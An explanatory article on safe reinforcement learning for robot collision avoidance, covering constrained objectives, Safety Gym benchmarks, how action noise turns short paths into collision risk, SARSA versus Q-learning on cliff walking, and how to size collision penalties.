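# Safe reinforcement learning for collision avoidance near obstacles

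## What a learning agent is asked to do near obstacles

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number after each action, and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring higher totals. Researchers use the method for tasks such as controlling robots and vehicles, and do most of the training in simulation, where a crash does no damage. In safe reinforcement learning, they look for behaviour that scores well while keeping some measure of harm within bounds. For a moving robot, the harm is usually a collision. Speed and safety conflict near obstacles because the shortest path past an obstacle almost touches it.

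Suppose a disc-shaped robot with a radius of 20 cm has to reach a goal four metres away, and a round pillar with a radius of 30 cm stands halfway along the straight line. The shortest route around the pillar is about 4.13 metres long, and on it the robot's edge scrapes along the pillar. A route that leaves 30 cm of free space is about 4.32 metres long. If the robot covers 10 cm per step and loses one point per step, the wider route takes 44 steps instead of 42, so the robot loses two more points. This is a small loss, but an agent scored only on its arrival time has no reason to accept it.

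An agent can also fail by being too cautious. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) describes a robot that must reach a rock on the far side of a pond without falling in. The shortest path is the riskiest because the robot does not know exactly how its surroundings will behave. But if the designer rewards it too much for avoiding risk, it may settle on a path so cautious that it never reaches the rock.

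### The basic terms

The *state* is everything about the situation that affects what happens next: the robot's position, heading and speed, and the positions of the pillar and the goal. An *action* is something the agent can choose at one step, such as a turning rate and a forward push. A *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each possible action. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and produces a *reward*, a single number. The rewards from one run, or episode, add up to the *return*. Designers often multiply a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the *discount factor* $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The *value function* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$.

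*Clearance* is the distance from the agent's surface to the nearest obstacle surface at a given moment. When the robot's centre is 60 cm from the pillar's centre, the clearance is 10 cm. A *collision* happens when the clearance reaches zero. A *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of states and actions in one run. The *safety margin* is the smallest clearance that a policy habitually keeps along its path. An observer can learn little about it from a single trajectory that passes the pillar at 2 cm, because the robot may normally pass at 20 cm and have slipped on that run.

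### Planners that already have the map

A robot that is given the obstacle positions can avoid collisions without learning. In the potential-field method, which Oussama Khatib introduced in the 1980s, the goal acts like the bottom of a bowl and each obstacle like a hill, and the robot moves downhill. A common formula for the hill's height is $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta\,(1/\rho - 1/\rho_0)^2$, where $\rho$ is the clearance, $\eta$ sets the strength of the repulsion and $\rho_0$ sets its range. The height is zero beyond $\rho_0$ and grows without limit as the clearance shrinks towards zero. Other planners enlarge every obstacle by the robot's radius plus a chosen margin, then search for the shortest path through the remaining space.

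Potential fields have a well-known weakness: if a pillar stands exactly on the line to the goal, the goal's pull and the pillar's push can cancel out, and the robot stops. The greater limitation is that the planner relies on a map. Learning becomes attractive when a robot has only sensor readings or its motion is hard to model, because a planner then has too little information. The drawback is that the engineer can no longer set the margin around obstacles in a settings file and has to measure the learned policy's margin instead.

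### Where the randomness comes from

*Action noise* is any random difference between the action the policy prefers and the action carried out. Its several causes look much the same in a recording but behave quite differently over an agent's lifetime.

The environment may replace the agent's chosen action with a random one. The *slip probability* is the chance of this at each step. Slips are typical of gridworlds, which are simple test worlds made of square cells, and they represent events such as a wheel losing its grip. The robot moves as intended on most steps but occasionally moves a whole cell in the wrong direction.

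Actuator error is smaller and more constant. For example, the policy commands a push of 0.50 and the motor delivers 0.47. Safety Gym, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks, can simulate this error by adding independent Gaussian noise to each component of the action. The default noise setting is 0.0, so unless a researcher changes it, results from Safety Gym concern robots whose motors execute commands exactly. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) provides a testbed that can separately disturb the control inputs, the state measurements and the robot's inertial properties. Measurement error isn't strictly action noise, since it affects what the agent senses, but a robot that misjudges a pillar's position by 10 cm can still hit it.

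During training, the agent must explore by deliberately trying actions it does not currently rate as best, to find out whether they are better. In a common scheme, the agent picks an action completely at random with a small probability $\varepsilon$ and the best-rated action otherwise.

Finally, the policy may be random. For continuous actions, the agent usually draws each action from a bell curve centred on a preferred value. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard training algorithm, the agent also explores through these draws, so during training the two causes, exploration and a random policy, are the same.

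Slips and actuator error remain after training because they come from the floor and the motors. The designer can switch off $\varepsilon$-exploration, but a random policy stays random until it is replaced with its *mode policy*, the deterministic policy that always takes the most likely action. An agent that trained with a lot of exploration may have learned to leave room for errors it will no longer make. An agent that trained in a simulator with perfect motors had no reason to learn to leave room for the errors that real motors will add, and this mismatch is more dangerous. A collision rate means little without a record of which kinds of noise were active during the measurement.

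### Reward under a cost limit

A Markov decision process is the formal name for the set-up described so far: states, actions, rewards, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a second number at each step, the cost $c_t$, and a *cost limit* $d$, the amount of expected cost per episode that the designer allows. The task is then

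$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big] \le d,$$

where $\tau$ is a trajectory produced by $\pi$, $T$ is the last step, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many runs, with whatever noise those runs contain.

The meaning of the limit $d$ depends on the choice of $c_t$. If the run ends at the first collision, and the cost is 1 at that moment and 0 otherwise, the expected cost equals the collision probability, so $d = 0.01$ allows one run in a hundred to end in a collision. If instead the cost is 1 for every step spent in contact, $d$ limits the average time in contact, and leaning on the pillar for 50 steps counts fifty times as much as bumping it once. The constraint can also take other forms, such as a limit on the worst runs instead of the average one.

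The same limit $d$ can permit very different behaviour in two papers if only one of them discounts the sums. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, uses plain sums, as the formula above does. Others, including Hazra and colleagues, discount both sums. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 300 steps into a run then counts about a twentieth as much as one at the start. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 25 on the plain sum allows 25 steps of cost 1, while the same limit on the discounted sum allows about 250 if they are spread evenly.

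With a separate cost for collisions, the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty before training. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the suite, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each completed trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, reckless driving can be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer sets the acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure raises the fine until the car meets it. Ray and colleagues argue more formally that nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to which level of safety. Too small a penalty produces an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may produce one that learns nothing.

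This argument is good but limited. In many problems, some fixed penalty would lead to the same policy as a given limit on the collision rate, so the constraint changes only which number a person has to choose. An engineer, a regulator and a passenger can argue about whether a collision rate is acceptable, which they can't do with a penalty of −37.

Their second argument, that a fixed penalty ignores the need for safety during training, is correct, but the formula does not ensure that safety either. It limits the average cost of the final policy and does not restrict what the agent does while learning. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not by itself specify how to explore within the limit, and they note that standard algorithms that learn only from fresh experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

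A more basic objection is that designers can get a cost function wrong just as they can a reward function, so separating the two may only move the difficulty. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach costs by example, as they can rewards. They also conjecture that a cost should carry over between tasks better than a reward does, since a rule against striking people holds whatever the robot is building. The objection is weaker for collisions with fixed obstacles, because contact with a pillar is about as easy to define as any harm in robotics, though deciding what cost to assign to a near miss is harder.

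### The test environments

*Cliff walking* comes from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The world is a grid of four rows and twelve columns, with the start in the bottom left corner, the goal in the bottom right, and a cliff in the ten cells between them. Each move earns a reward of −1, while stepping into the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The shortest path takes 13 moves and runs along the edge of the cliff, while a path along the top row takes 17. In the standard version, the agent always moves in the direction it chooses, so once it knows the way, it falls only when it explores. This is why two standard learning rules settle on different paths.

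A *lava gridworld* applies the same idea to a map where some cells contain lava, and stepping into one ends the run. In the version from DeepMind's 2017 suite *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the passage through the lava shifts by one cell after training. An agent that has learned to avoid lava should cope with this, but one that has memorised a sequence of moves steps into the lava.

The *Goal* tasks of Safety Gym and its successor Safety-Gymnasium are closer to robotics. A simulated robot moves continuously over a floor to a goal area. When it arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere and the rest of the layout stays the same. The robot receives reward for reaching goals and for moving towards them. The simplest robot, Point, has one actuator for turning and another for driving forwards or backwards, each taking commands between −1 and 1. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the layout changes at random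 between episodes, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised path.

The Point robot receives no map. Its own sensors measure acceleration, velocity, rotation and magnetic field along three axes each, which gives twelve numbers. A simulated lidar, a range sensor that covers many directions at once, detects objects around the robot. Each lidar in Safety-Gymnasium detects a single class of object, so the goal lidar detects only the goal. The documentation lists 16 values and a maximum distance of 3 for this lidar.

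Level 0 of each task has no dangers. Level 1 adds hazards, which are circles on the floor that the robot should not enter, and one vase that it can hit without incurring a cost. Level 2 has more hazards, and vases that do incur a cost when hit. By default, the cost is 1 at any step with an unsafe interaction and 0 at any other. The suite includes solid pillars, but the standard Goal tasks leave them out. Hazards are not solid, so the robot can drive straight through one and incur a cost only for the steps it spends inside. Cost in these tasks therefore measures time in forbidden areas, not the number of impacts.

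The suite supplies the costs and leaves the limit to the user. Ray and colleagues used $d = 25$, which amounts to 2.5% of the steps in an episode, and later work has largely kept that figure. It is a convention for comparing algorithms and was not derived from a tolerable level of risk. A warehouse robot that spent 25 steps of every run where it should not be would soon be taken out of service.

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt Safety Gym after the software linking it to its physics simulator, MuJoCo, lost support. It also added robots and tasks, and adjusted the models of the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating too much. Because the robots now move slightly differently, costs from the two suites are not strictly comparable.

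In their measurements, a Point robot trained with ordinary PPO on reward alone, with no safety objective, had an average cost of 48.2 per episode on the level 1 Goal task, so it spent roughly one step in twenty inside a hazard. On level 2, the average cost was 159.3.

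## How action noise turns a short path into a collision risk

If a reward consists only of a fixed penalty for each step and a penalty for collisions, it is the same at every clearance above zero. If the motors also carry out every command exactly, the total reward for a collision-free path depends only on its number of steps, so the best path passes as close to the obstacle as it can without touching it. Raising the collision penalty doesn't change the best path, because an agent that follows it exactly doesn't collide.

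Because the return depends on the number of whole steps, the shortest path doesn't always earn more than slightly longer ones. The robot that had to get round a pillar covers 10 cm per step, so it needs 42 steps for any route between 4.1 and 4.2 metres. Routes with clearances from zero to about 13 cm all fall in that range and earn the same return, so chance in training determines which one the agent learns. With shorter steps, the tie disappears and the path that grazes the pillar earns the highest return.

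Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, measured the effect on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a goal past two pillars. The policy receives the position and velocity of the arm's tip and the position of the goal, but no information about the pillars. The pillars have the same nominal positions in every run but shift by up to 15 mm to either side. Thirty policies, trained separately with no reward for keeping a distance, passed the pillars with an average minimum clearance of 9.6 mm and collided in 6.5% of runs. When Hao increased the pillars' radius from 30 to 35 mm without retraining the policies, the collision rate rose to 30.1%.

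The disturbance in this experiment came from the pillars, not the arm's own actions, but a thin margin fails in the same way in both cases. The penalty for contact was also small, at 0.2 for each step inside a pillar compared with a constant step penalty of 0.05, and the arm could pass straight through the pillars.

### The corridor example

The collision penalty starts to matter once actions are noisy, and a small gridworld is enough to work out how much. Suppose an agent has to travel past a hazard ten cells long. On the *near path*, it makes ten moves along the row directly beside the hazard. Each move has a 2.5% chance of slipping the agent one cell into the hazard instead of forward, which counts as a collision and ends the run. This figure corresponds to a 10% chance that a random action replaces the intended one, with all four directions equally likely. The example leaves out slips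 in the other three directions, which mostly delay the agent.

The agent gets through only if it avoids a slip ten times in a row, so its collision probability is

$$1 - 0.975^{10} = 0.224.$$

The *far path* runs one cell further out. The agent steps out before the hazard begins and steps back in after it ends, so it makes 12 moves instead of 10. A single slip puts it in the near row, and it collides only if its next move, which would take it back out, also slips. The first slip can happen on any of ten moves, and each of the two slips has a 2.5% chance. The collision probability is therefore about $10 \times 0.025^2$, or 0.6%, which is about 35 times lower than on the 10-move path.

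Whether a return-maximising agent makes those two moves depends on the cost of a collision. Call this cost $C$ and measure it in step costs. The near path takes fewer than ten moves on average, because a run that crashes stops early. The expected number is $1 + 0.975 + \dots + 0.975^9 = 8.95$. The expected total costs are therefore

$$\text{near: } 8.95 + 0.224\,C \qquad\qquad \text{far: } 12 + 0.006\,C,$$

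and they are equal at $C \approx 3.05/0.217 \approx 14$. At $C = 10$ the near path costs 11.2 and the far path 12.1, so a perfectly trained agent takes the near path and crashes in more than a fifth of its runs. At $C = 100$ the near path costs 31.3 and the far path 12.6.

The break-even penalty of 14 accounts for the steps that an early crash avoids. Comparing only the path lengths, 10 moves and 12, leaves these out and gives $2/0.217$, or about 9. A designer who relies on that lower figure and sets the penalty at 12 to be safe will get an agent that stays close to the hazard. The figure of 14 is slightly low because it ignores the moves that the agent makes while recovering from slips on the far path. These add about half a move per run, and counting them raises the break-even point to about 16.

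Ending the episode early by crashing can have a larger effect than this. In preliminary runs, Hao let a collision end the episode, and the policy without a distance term collapsed to a 100% collision rate during training. Hao treats this as a failure to learn and does not trace its cause. One possible explanation is that the arm loses reward at every step in proportion to its distance from the goal, so crashing early stops those losses.

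The break-even point also moves with the noise:

| Chance of a slip towards the hazard, per move | Collisions on the near path | Collisions on the far path | Break-even cost of a collision, in step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 0.03% | 46 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.1% | 26 |
| 2.5% | 22.4% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 5% | 40.1% | 2.6% | 11 |

Suppose the penalty for a collision equals the penalty for 20 steps. With a 2.5% chance of a slip, the agent takes the far path and collides in 0.6% of runs. If an engineer fits better wheels that lower the chance to 1% and retrains the agent with the same penalty, it takes the near path and collides in 9.6% of runs. The agent is still maximising its return correctly, because the steps it saves on the shorter path now outweigh the added expected collision penalty.

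People seem to weigh their own noise in a similar way. In *Speeded Reaching Movements around Invisible Obstacles*, Hudson, Wolfe and Maloney (2012) paid volunteers for touching a target and fined them for accidentally touching a virtual obstacle between the start and the target. The volunteers' movements agreed well with the predictions of an ideal planner that has the same motor noise and picks the movement with the highest expected gain. Such a planner needs no separate rule for how far to stay from the obstacle, because the fine and the noise determine its margin.

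### Sideways error in continuous motion

A robot on a real floor drifts by centimetres and not by whole cells. Suppose it drives alongside a wall for 50 steps at an intended clearance $c$, and at each step its actual position is off by an independent Gaussian error with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 5$ cm. It collides if any one of these errors takes it further than $c$ towards the wall. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve, the collision probability is

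$$1 - \Phi(c/\sigma)^{50}.$$

A clearance of 10 cm is two standard deviations of the noise. The collision risk at each step is 2.3%, about the same as in the corridor, but over 50 steps it grows to 68%. Over the same 50 steps, the risk is 6.5% at 15 cm and 0.16% at 20 cm. If the noise is Gaussian, doubling the clearance from 10 cm to 20 cm makes a collision more than 400 times less likely, because the tail of the distribution falls so steeply.

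Much of this depends on the errors being independent. A badly calibrated sensor might instead shift the robot by the same amount throughout a run. Each run then contains one draw instead of fifty, and the collision probability at 10 cm falls from 68% to 2.3%. If each error lasts for ten steps, there are five draws and the probability is about 11%. But if the robot can keep driving after contact, the expected number of steps in contact is 1.1 per run whether the errors are independent or constant. With constant errors, all the contact occurs in a few runs. A limit on the expected number of steps in contact is therefore equally strict for both kinds of error, while a limit on the collision probability is harder to meet when errors are independent.

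Errors are more dangerous when they accumulate. Suppose each step adds an independent random sideways displacement with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and the robot never corrects for it. After $n$ steps, its position has a standard deviation of $5\sqrt{n}$ cm, or 35 cm after 50 steps. Over those 50 steps, it hits a wall 10 cm from its path in roughly 70% of runs, and a wall 20 cm away in about half. Steering back toward the path helps much more than this extra clearance. If the robot removes half of its offset at every step, the standard deviation settles at 5.8 cm, and if it removes only a tenth, at 11.5 cm. The clearance a robot needs therefore depends on both how noisy its motors are and how well it corrects its course.

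Independent noise in a robot's actions produces correlated errors in its position. An error in a push changes the robot's speed, which shifts its position at every later step until the robot corrects it. *Stochastic Optimal Control for Modeling Reaching Movements in the Presence of Obstacles* (Singh, Berman and Nisky, 2017) includes this effect in a model of a human hand. The command in the model sets the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, so an error affects acceleration first, then velocity, then position.

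The noise in their model also has a standard deviation proportional to the control signal, so stronger commands are less precise. The hand can therefore avoid an obstacle either by keeping its distance or by slowing down nearby. Singh and colleagues computed one trajectory of each kind between the same start and goal, both with an avoidance probability of 0.94. Their constraint applies this probability to each moment separately, not to the whole movement. The simulated reaches in *An integrative computational approach for obstacle avoidance during action selection* use the same kind of noise, and the model updates the collision probability after every step.

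An agent penalized for each step will usually keep further from an obstacle rather than slow down. For the robot beside the wall, assume again that the errors are independent, and that halving the speed halves their size. At a clearance of 10 cm, halving the speed cuts the collision probability from 68% to 0.3% but adds 50 steps. Moving 10 cm further out has a similar effect and might add only two or three. Slowing down makes sense mainly where there is no room to move out, such as in a doorway. It also helps less when errors accumulate without correction, because a slower robot takes more steps. In that case, halving the speed reduces the final spread only from 35 to 25 cm, and the robot still hits the wall in about 65% of runs. The agent has no reason to learn to slow down in the corridor, or in a simulator where the noise stays the same size at lower speeds.

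### SARSA and Q-learning in cliff walking

The noise discussed so far comes from the floor, the motors or the sensors. Exploration adds more noise during training, and whether an agent leaves room for it depends on the learning rule. Sutton and Barto compare two rules on the cliff-walking grid in Example 6.6 of their textbook. The task is similar to the corridor. The agent explores with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ over four directions, so in each of the ten cells along the edge it has a 2.5% chance of stepping off.

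Both rules learn an *action value* $Q(s,a)$, the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and carries on from there. After each move, the agent shifts $Q(s,a)$ part of the way towards a target, which it computes from the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$:

| Rule | Target for $Q(s,a)$ | Next action in the target |
|---|---|---|
| SARSA | $r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$ | The action $a'$ that the agent takes next, even if it is a random one |
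| Q-learning | $r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(s', b)$ | The best-rated action, whether or not the agent takes it |

SARSA is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. In cliff walking the discount factor $\gamma$ is 1.

Consider a cell on the edge, ten moves from the goal. For an agent that never explores again, moving forward from there is worth −10. Moving up or back is worth −12, because the agent has to make up the lost ground. Stepping off the cliff is worth −113, which is 100 points for the fall and 13 for the walk from the start. Q-learning puts the maximum, −10, into its target. SARSA uses whichever action comes next, and with these values its target averages

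$$0.925 \times (-10) + 0.025 \times (-12 - 12 - 113) \approx -12.7.$$

The 2.7-point difference is the value lost by exploring beside the cliff. SARSA subtracts this loss again in every cell along the edge, until a path further away has the higher value. A Q-learning agent also falls off during training and correctly learns that stepping off is worth −113. But its update uses only the highest-valued action in the next cell, so the −113 never lowers the value of the cells leading up to the fall.

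In Sutton and Barto's experiment, Q-learning learned the values of the path along the edge, and SARSA learned the longer path through the upper part of the grid. Q-learning received less reward per episode during training because it kept falling off. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) repeats the comparison with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and finds the same pattern. SARSA may be more cautious than necessary. The textbook draws the safer path along the top row, two rows above the edge. By the corridor calculation, a path one row above the edge would already reduce the risk of falling from beside the cliff to about 0.6%, and the two extra moves to reach the top row lose more reward than they save by preventing falls. A likely reason for the extra caution is that SARSA learns from single sampled moves, so one unlucky fall can lower a cell's estimated value for a long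 time.

SARSA's final path depends on how exploration ends. If the designer sets $\varepsilon$ to zero after training, the Q-learning agent takes its 13 moves along the edge and never falls, because moves in this world are exact. The SARSA agent that follows the top row never falls either, but it loses four points per run because its path takes 17 moves. If the designer instead lowers $\varepsilon$ gradually during training, SARSA becomes less cautious as exploration decreases. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives the general result that SARSA converges to the values of the exploring policy, and reaches the optimal values only if exploration falls to zero while the agent still tries every action often enough. Under a schedule that meets this condition, both agents end up on the edge.

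Testing a trained agent without action noise can hide this risk. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* notes that researchers often train Q-learning agents with exploration and then test them without it. In cliff walking, an agent that leaves no margin from the edge has no falls in such a test, but it will fall in about 22% of attempts on a floor with the same slips as the corridor.

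Q-learning leaves out only the randomness that the agent adds to its own choices. It does account for noise from the environment, such as a slippery floor, because a slip changes the next state and the reward, which are both in Q-learning's target. If the floor had been slippery during training, choosing "forward" on the edge would sometimes have ended in a fall, and the value of that choice would have dropped under either rule. An engineer who expects slippery floors can therefore use Q-learning safely in this respect, as long as the training floor is slippery too.

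SARSA's margin likewise depends on the policy that produced its data. *Language-Conditioned Offline RL for Multi-Robot Navigation* (2024) applies this family of rules to recorded data, where the next action comes from the policy that made the recording. Recordings from a noisy policy therefore lead to wider margins than recordings from a careful one. Expected SARSA, a variant, replaces the recorded next action with an average over the policy's own action probabilities. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) find that rewarding an agent for keeping its actions random (entropy regularisation) also moves the path away from the cliff, even with a rule that otherwise learns the path along the edge.

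### Indecision in front of an obstacle

Small errors can also cause a crash when the planned path has plenty of clearance. An obstacle directly ahead leaves two equally good routes, one on each side. A trained policy typically steers left when the vehicle is left of the centre line and right when it is to the right. Near the line, a small error can put the measured position on the wrong side, so the vehicle steers the wrong way. If the error has the opposite sign at the next step, the steering commands cancel out while the vehicle keeps moving toward the obstacle.

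de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022), in *Hysteresis-Based RL*, demonstrated this with a simulated vehicle that moves forward at a constant speed and chooses among five sideways speeds. They trained it with a deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network in place of a table. Its reward was the same on both sides of the obstacle. They then added noise of magnitude 0.1 to the measured sideways position. From starting points 0.15 to the left and right of the centre line, the vehicle passed the obstacle and reached the target. From the centre line itself, it crashed.

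Policies with continuous steering have a related weakness. A neural network's output generally changes smoothly with its input, so between the positions where the policy steers hard left and hard right, there is one where it steers almost straight ahead. De Priester and colleagues also trained a PPO policy to move a point around a circle to a target. When the point started exactly opposite the target, with measurement noise of the same magnitude, it was still close to its starting position after four seconds. Potential-field planners can stall in front of a pillar for much the same reason.

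Their remedy is *hysteresis*, the principle that keeps a thermostat from switching on and off around a single temperature. After the first training run, an algorithm locates the line where the policy changes direction. The designer divides the space into two regions that overlap around this line and trains a separate policy for each, starting from the original agent. The vehicle follows one policy until it leaves that policy's region, then switches to the other. A vehicle that has begun to steer left keeps steering left, even if one measurement puts it slightly to the right of the line. The overlap must be wider than the measurement noise. In the obstacle test, the overlap was at least 0.11 wide and the noise was 0.1. The vehicle got past the obstacle from all five starting points, including the centre line.

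This evidence shows that such crashes can happen but gives little indication of how often, because de Priester and colleagues plot individual trajectories and do not report collision rates. Their vehicle cannot brake, and random errors will often push a vehicle off the centre line in time to pass the obstacle. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so an overlap of fixed width makes false switches rare but cannot rule them out. A larger safety margin would not solve the problem, because a policy that keeps half a metre from the obstacle still has to choose a side. An evaluation that starts most runs away from the centre line will rarely test that choice.

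Engineers have since used the same remedy in hand-designed controllers. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) places a buffer zone between the mode for driving to the target and the mode for going around an obstacle, so that small disturbances do not switch the robot back and forth between them. *A Safe Hybrid Control Framework for Car-like Robot with Guaranteed Global Path-Invariance* (2025) uses two distance thresholds instead of a plain switch, which arbitrarily small noise can disrupt.

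## Choosing the collision penalty and the proximity cost

The simplest way to make an agent keep its distance from obstacles is to change its reward. A designer can raise the collision penalty, which applies only when the agent hits something, or add a proximity cost, which applies when it comes close. A higher collision penalty moves the agent's path away from obstacles only if its errors sometimes cause collisions, while a proximity cost does so even if the agent moves exactly as intended.

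### Penalties that are too small or too large

If the penalty is below the break-even point, the agent in the corridor stays beside the hazard and crashes in more than a fifth of its runs. A huge penalty makes the best policy a safe one, but the agent may take far longer to find it.

Suppose an agent moves each value estimate a tenth of the way towards its latest target. A single crash with a penalty of 1,000 lowers the estimate for that move by about 100 points, while the corridor's two paths differ by only two steps, or two points. Each time the agent later makes the same move from that cell without crashing, it removes a tenth of the remaining error, so it needs nearly 40 safe repeats to bring the error down to two points. With a penalty of 100, it needs about 15. The agent may never make these repeats, because the low estimate leads it to avoid the move. If it crashes often before it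 has ever found the goal, it can learn to stand still, since waiting loses one point per step and moving risks losing 1,000.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2024) uses a chain walk, a very small test problem, to show that too small a penalty can make the optimal policy unsafe, while too large a penalty can lengthen training. The title stands for "reward-only safe reinforcement learning", and the paper's premise is that a well-chosen penalty can make the policy safe without a separate cost limit.

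The usable range of penalty weights can be narrow. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) compares weights of 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 for a penalty on violating constraints. Ordinary training earned the highest return at 0.1 and did not converge with weights above 1. These values mean little outside that task because they depend on the size of its other rewards. The evaluation used a safety filter, which replaces dangerous actions, so the returns don't show how safe the policies were on their own.

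### How large a penalty is enough

If an agent can avoid failure with certainty, some finite penalty always makes the optimal policy do so. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves this and finds that any larger penalty works too, so the designer doesn't have to hit an exact value. But on a slippery floor, no path is free of risk. In the corridor, each further row away from the hazard takes two more moves and removes most of the remaining risk, and an agent will make those moves only if the penalty is large enough:

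| Path | Moves | Collision probability | Collision penalty above which it becomes worthwhile, in step costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beside the hazard | 10 | 22.4% | none needed |
| One row out | 12 | 0.6% | 14 |
| Two rows out | 14 | 0.016% | 330 |
| Three rows out | 16 | 0.0004% | 13,000 |

The probabilities in the lower rows are approximate, but they clearly show that once an agent is one row away from the obstacle, the designer has to multiply the penalty by 20 or more to move the agent another row away. Because no penalty is simply "large enough", the designer has to decide how bad a collision is.

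If a designer would accept a collision in 5% of runs, the fastest policy within that limit takes the near path in one run out of five and the far path in the others. No fixed penalty reliably produces this mixture. If these are the only two paths, the agent always takes the near one when the penalty is below 14 and the far one when it is above. At exactly 14, both paths have the same expected return, so the agent could just as well take the near path every time. *Safe Value Functions* identifies this as a general problem with using penalties to meet a permitted level of risk.

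For driving, *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives a sufficient penalty from a worst case. It assumes that once a vehicle is on an unsafe course, a violation becomes inevitable within $H$ steps, so the penalty must outweigh any reward the vehicle could collect before then. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 0 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and the vehicle receives a single penalty $P$ when it crashes. A safe run loses at most 100 points, however long it lasts, because $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. A run that crashes after $H$ steps loses at least $0.99^H P$. Every safe run therefore beats every crash if $P$ exceeds $100/0.99^H$, which is about 111 for $H = 10$ and 273 for $H = 100$. The required penalty grows with $H$ because discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later.

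This reasoning ranks individual runs, but an agent chooses between policies, and on a slippery floor every policy produces some safe runs and some crashes. A penalty of 111 is enough to move the corridor agent one row out, but not two.

### The Minmax penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that makes the optimal policy as safe as the environment allows, whatever the other rewards in the task are. They call the smallest penalty with this property the *Minmax penalty*. When they first published the idea in 2023, they gave a formula for it:

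$$\bar{R} = \min\Big(R_{\text{MIN}},\; (R_{\text{MIN}} - R_{\text{MAX}})\,\frac{D}{C}\Big).$$

$R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are the lowest and highest rewards the agent can earn in a single step. When the agent enters an unsafe state, the run ends and the agent receives $\bar{R}$ instead of the ordinary reward.

The *diameter* $D$ is the longest expected time to the end of a run, taken over all starting states and all policies that are certain to end the run eventually. The *controllability* $C$ measures how much the agent's choices affect its safety. It is the smallest non-zero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of a safe ending, measured from the starting state where the two policies differ most. (In the corridor formulas, $C$ stood for the cost of a collision.)

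Choosing a safer policy might reduce the agent's reward by as much as $R_{\text{MAX}} - R_{\text{MIN}}$ on each of $D$ steps, and might raise its probability of a safe ending by as little as $C$. The formula divides the largest possible total loss by $C$, so the penalty is big enough even in this case.

According to the 2023 theorem, a penalty harsher than $\bar{R}$ makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, whereas a milder one makes the optimal policy unsafe whatever the task rewards.

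The corridor is a counterexample to the second claim. Suppose the agent can choose only between the near and far paths, each move earns −1, and reaching the goal earns 0. The diameter is then about 12 moves, and the controllability is the difference between the two collision probabilities, 0.217. The formula gives a penalty of $12/0.217$, or about 55. But the agent switches to the far path at a penalty of about 15, which is the break-even value of 14 plus the step cost that the penalty replaces. At a penalty of 30, its optimal policy is therefore the safer of the two, contrary to the theorem.

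The claim cannot hold for all task rewards. If the quickest way to the goal leads straight away from the hazard, for example, the agent takes the safe route without any penalty. The formula gives a cautious upper estimate of the penalty because it combines the slowest run with the smallest gain in safety, and the two rarely occur in the same decision. If the agent can also travel two rows out, the controllability falls to 0.006 and the formula gives a penalty of about 2,300, although about 330 is enough.

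In the 2024 version of the work, Nangue Tasse and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the Minmax penalty instead of an exact value. They state that estimating the penalty accurately is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every large environment. This is consistent with the corridor result.

The first claim also needs the condition that $R_{\text{MAX}}$ is not negative. If every step earns −1, including the one that reaches the goal, then $R_{\text{MIN}}$ and $R_{\text{MAX}}$ are both −1, and the formula gives −1. A penalty of 10 is far harsher, yet the corridor agent still takes the near path. The proof assumes that no run can earn more than $R_{\text{MAX}}$ multiplied by $D$. With a negative $R_{\text{MAX}}$ this is false, because a run of nine moves earns −9, which is more than the assumed maximum of −12. A designer can avoid the problem by using zero for $R_{\text{MAX}}$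 whenever all the task's rewards are negative.

### Learning the penalty from values

The algorithm doesn't require $D$ or $C$, which an engineer rarely knows. *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of the work. While the agent learns its task, the algorithm tracks the lowest and highest values estimated for any state. Whenever the agent enters an unsafe state, the algorithm replaces the reward with a penalty equal to the difference between those two values. The method works with any standard learning algorithm and adds no settings for the designer to tune.

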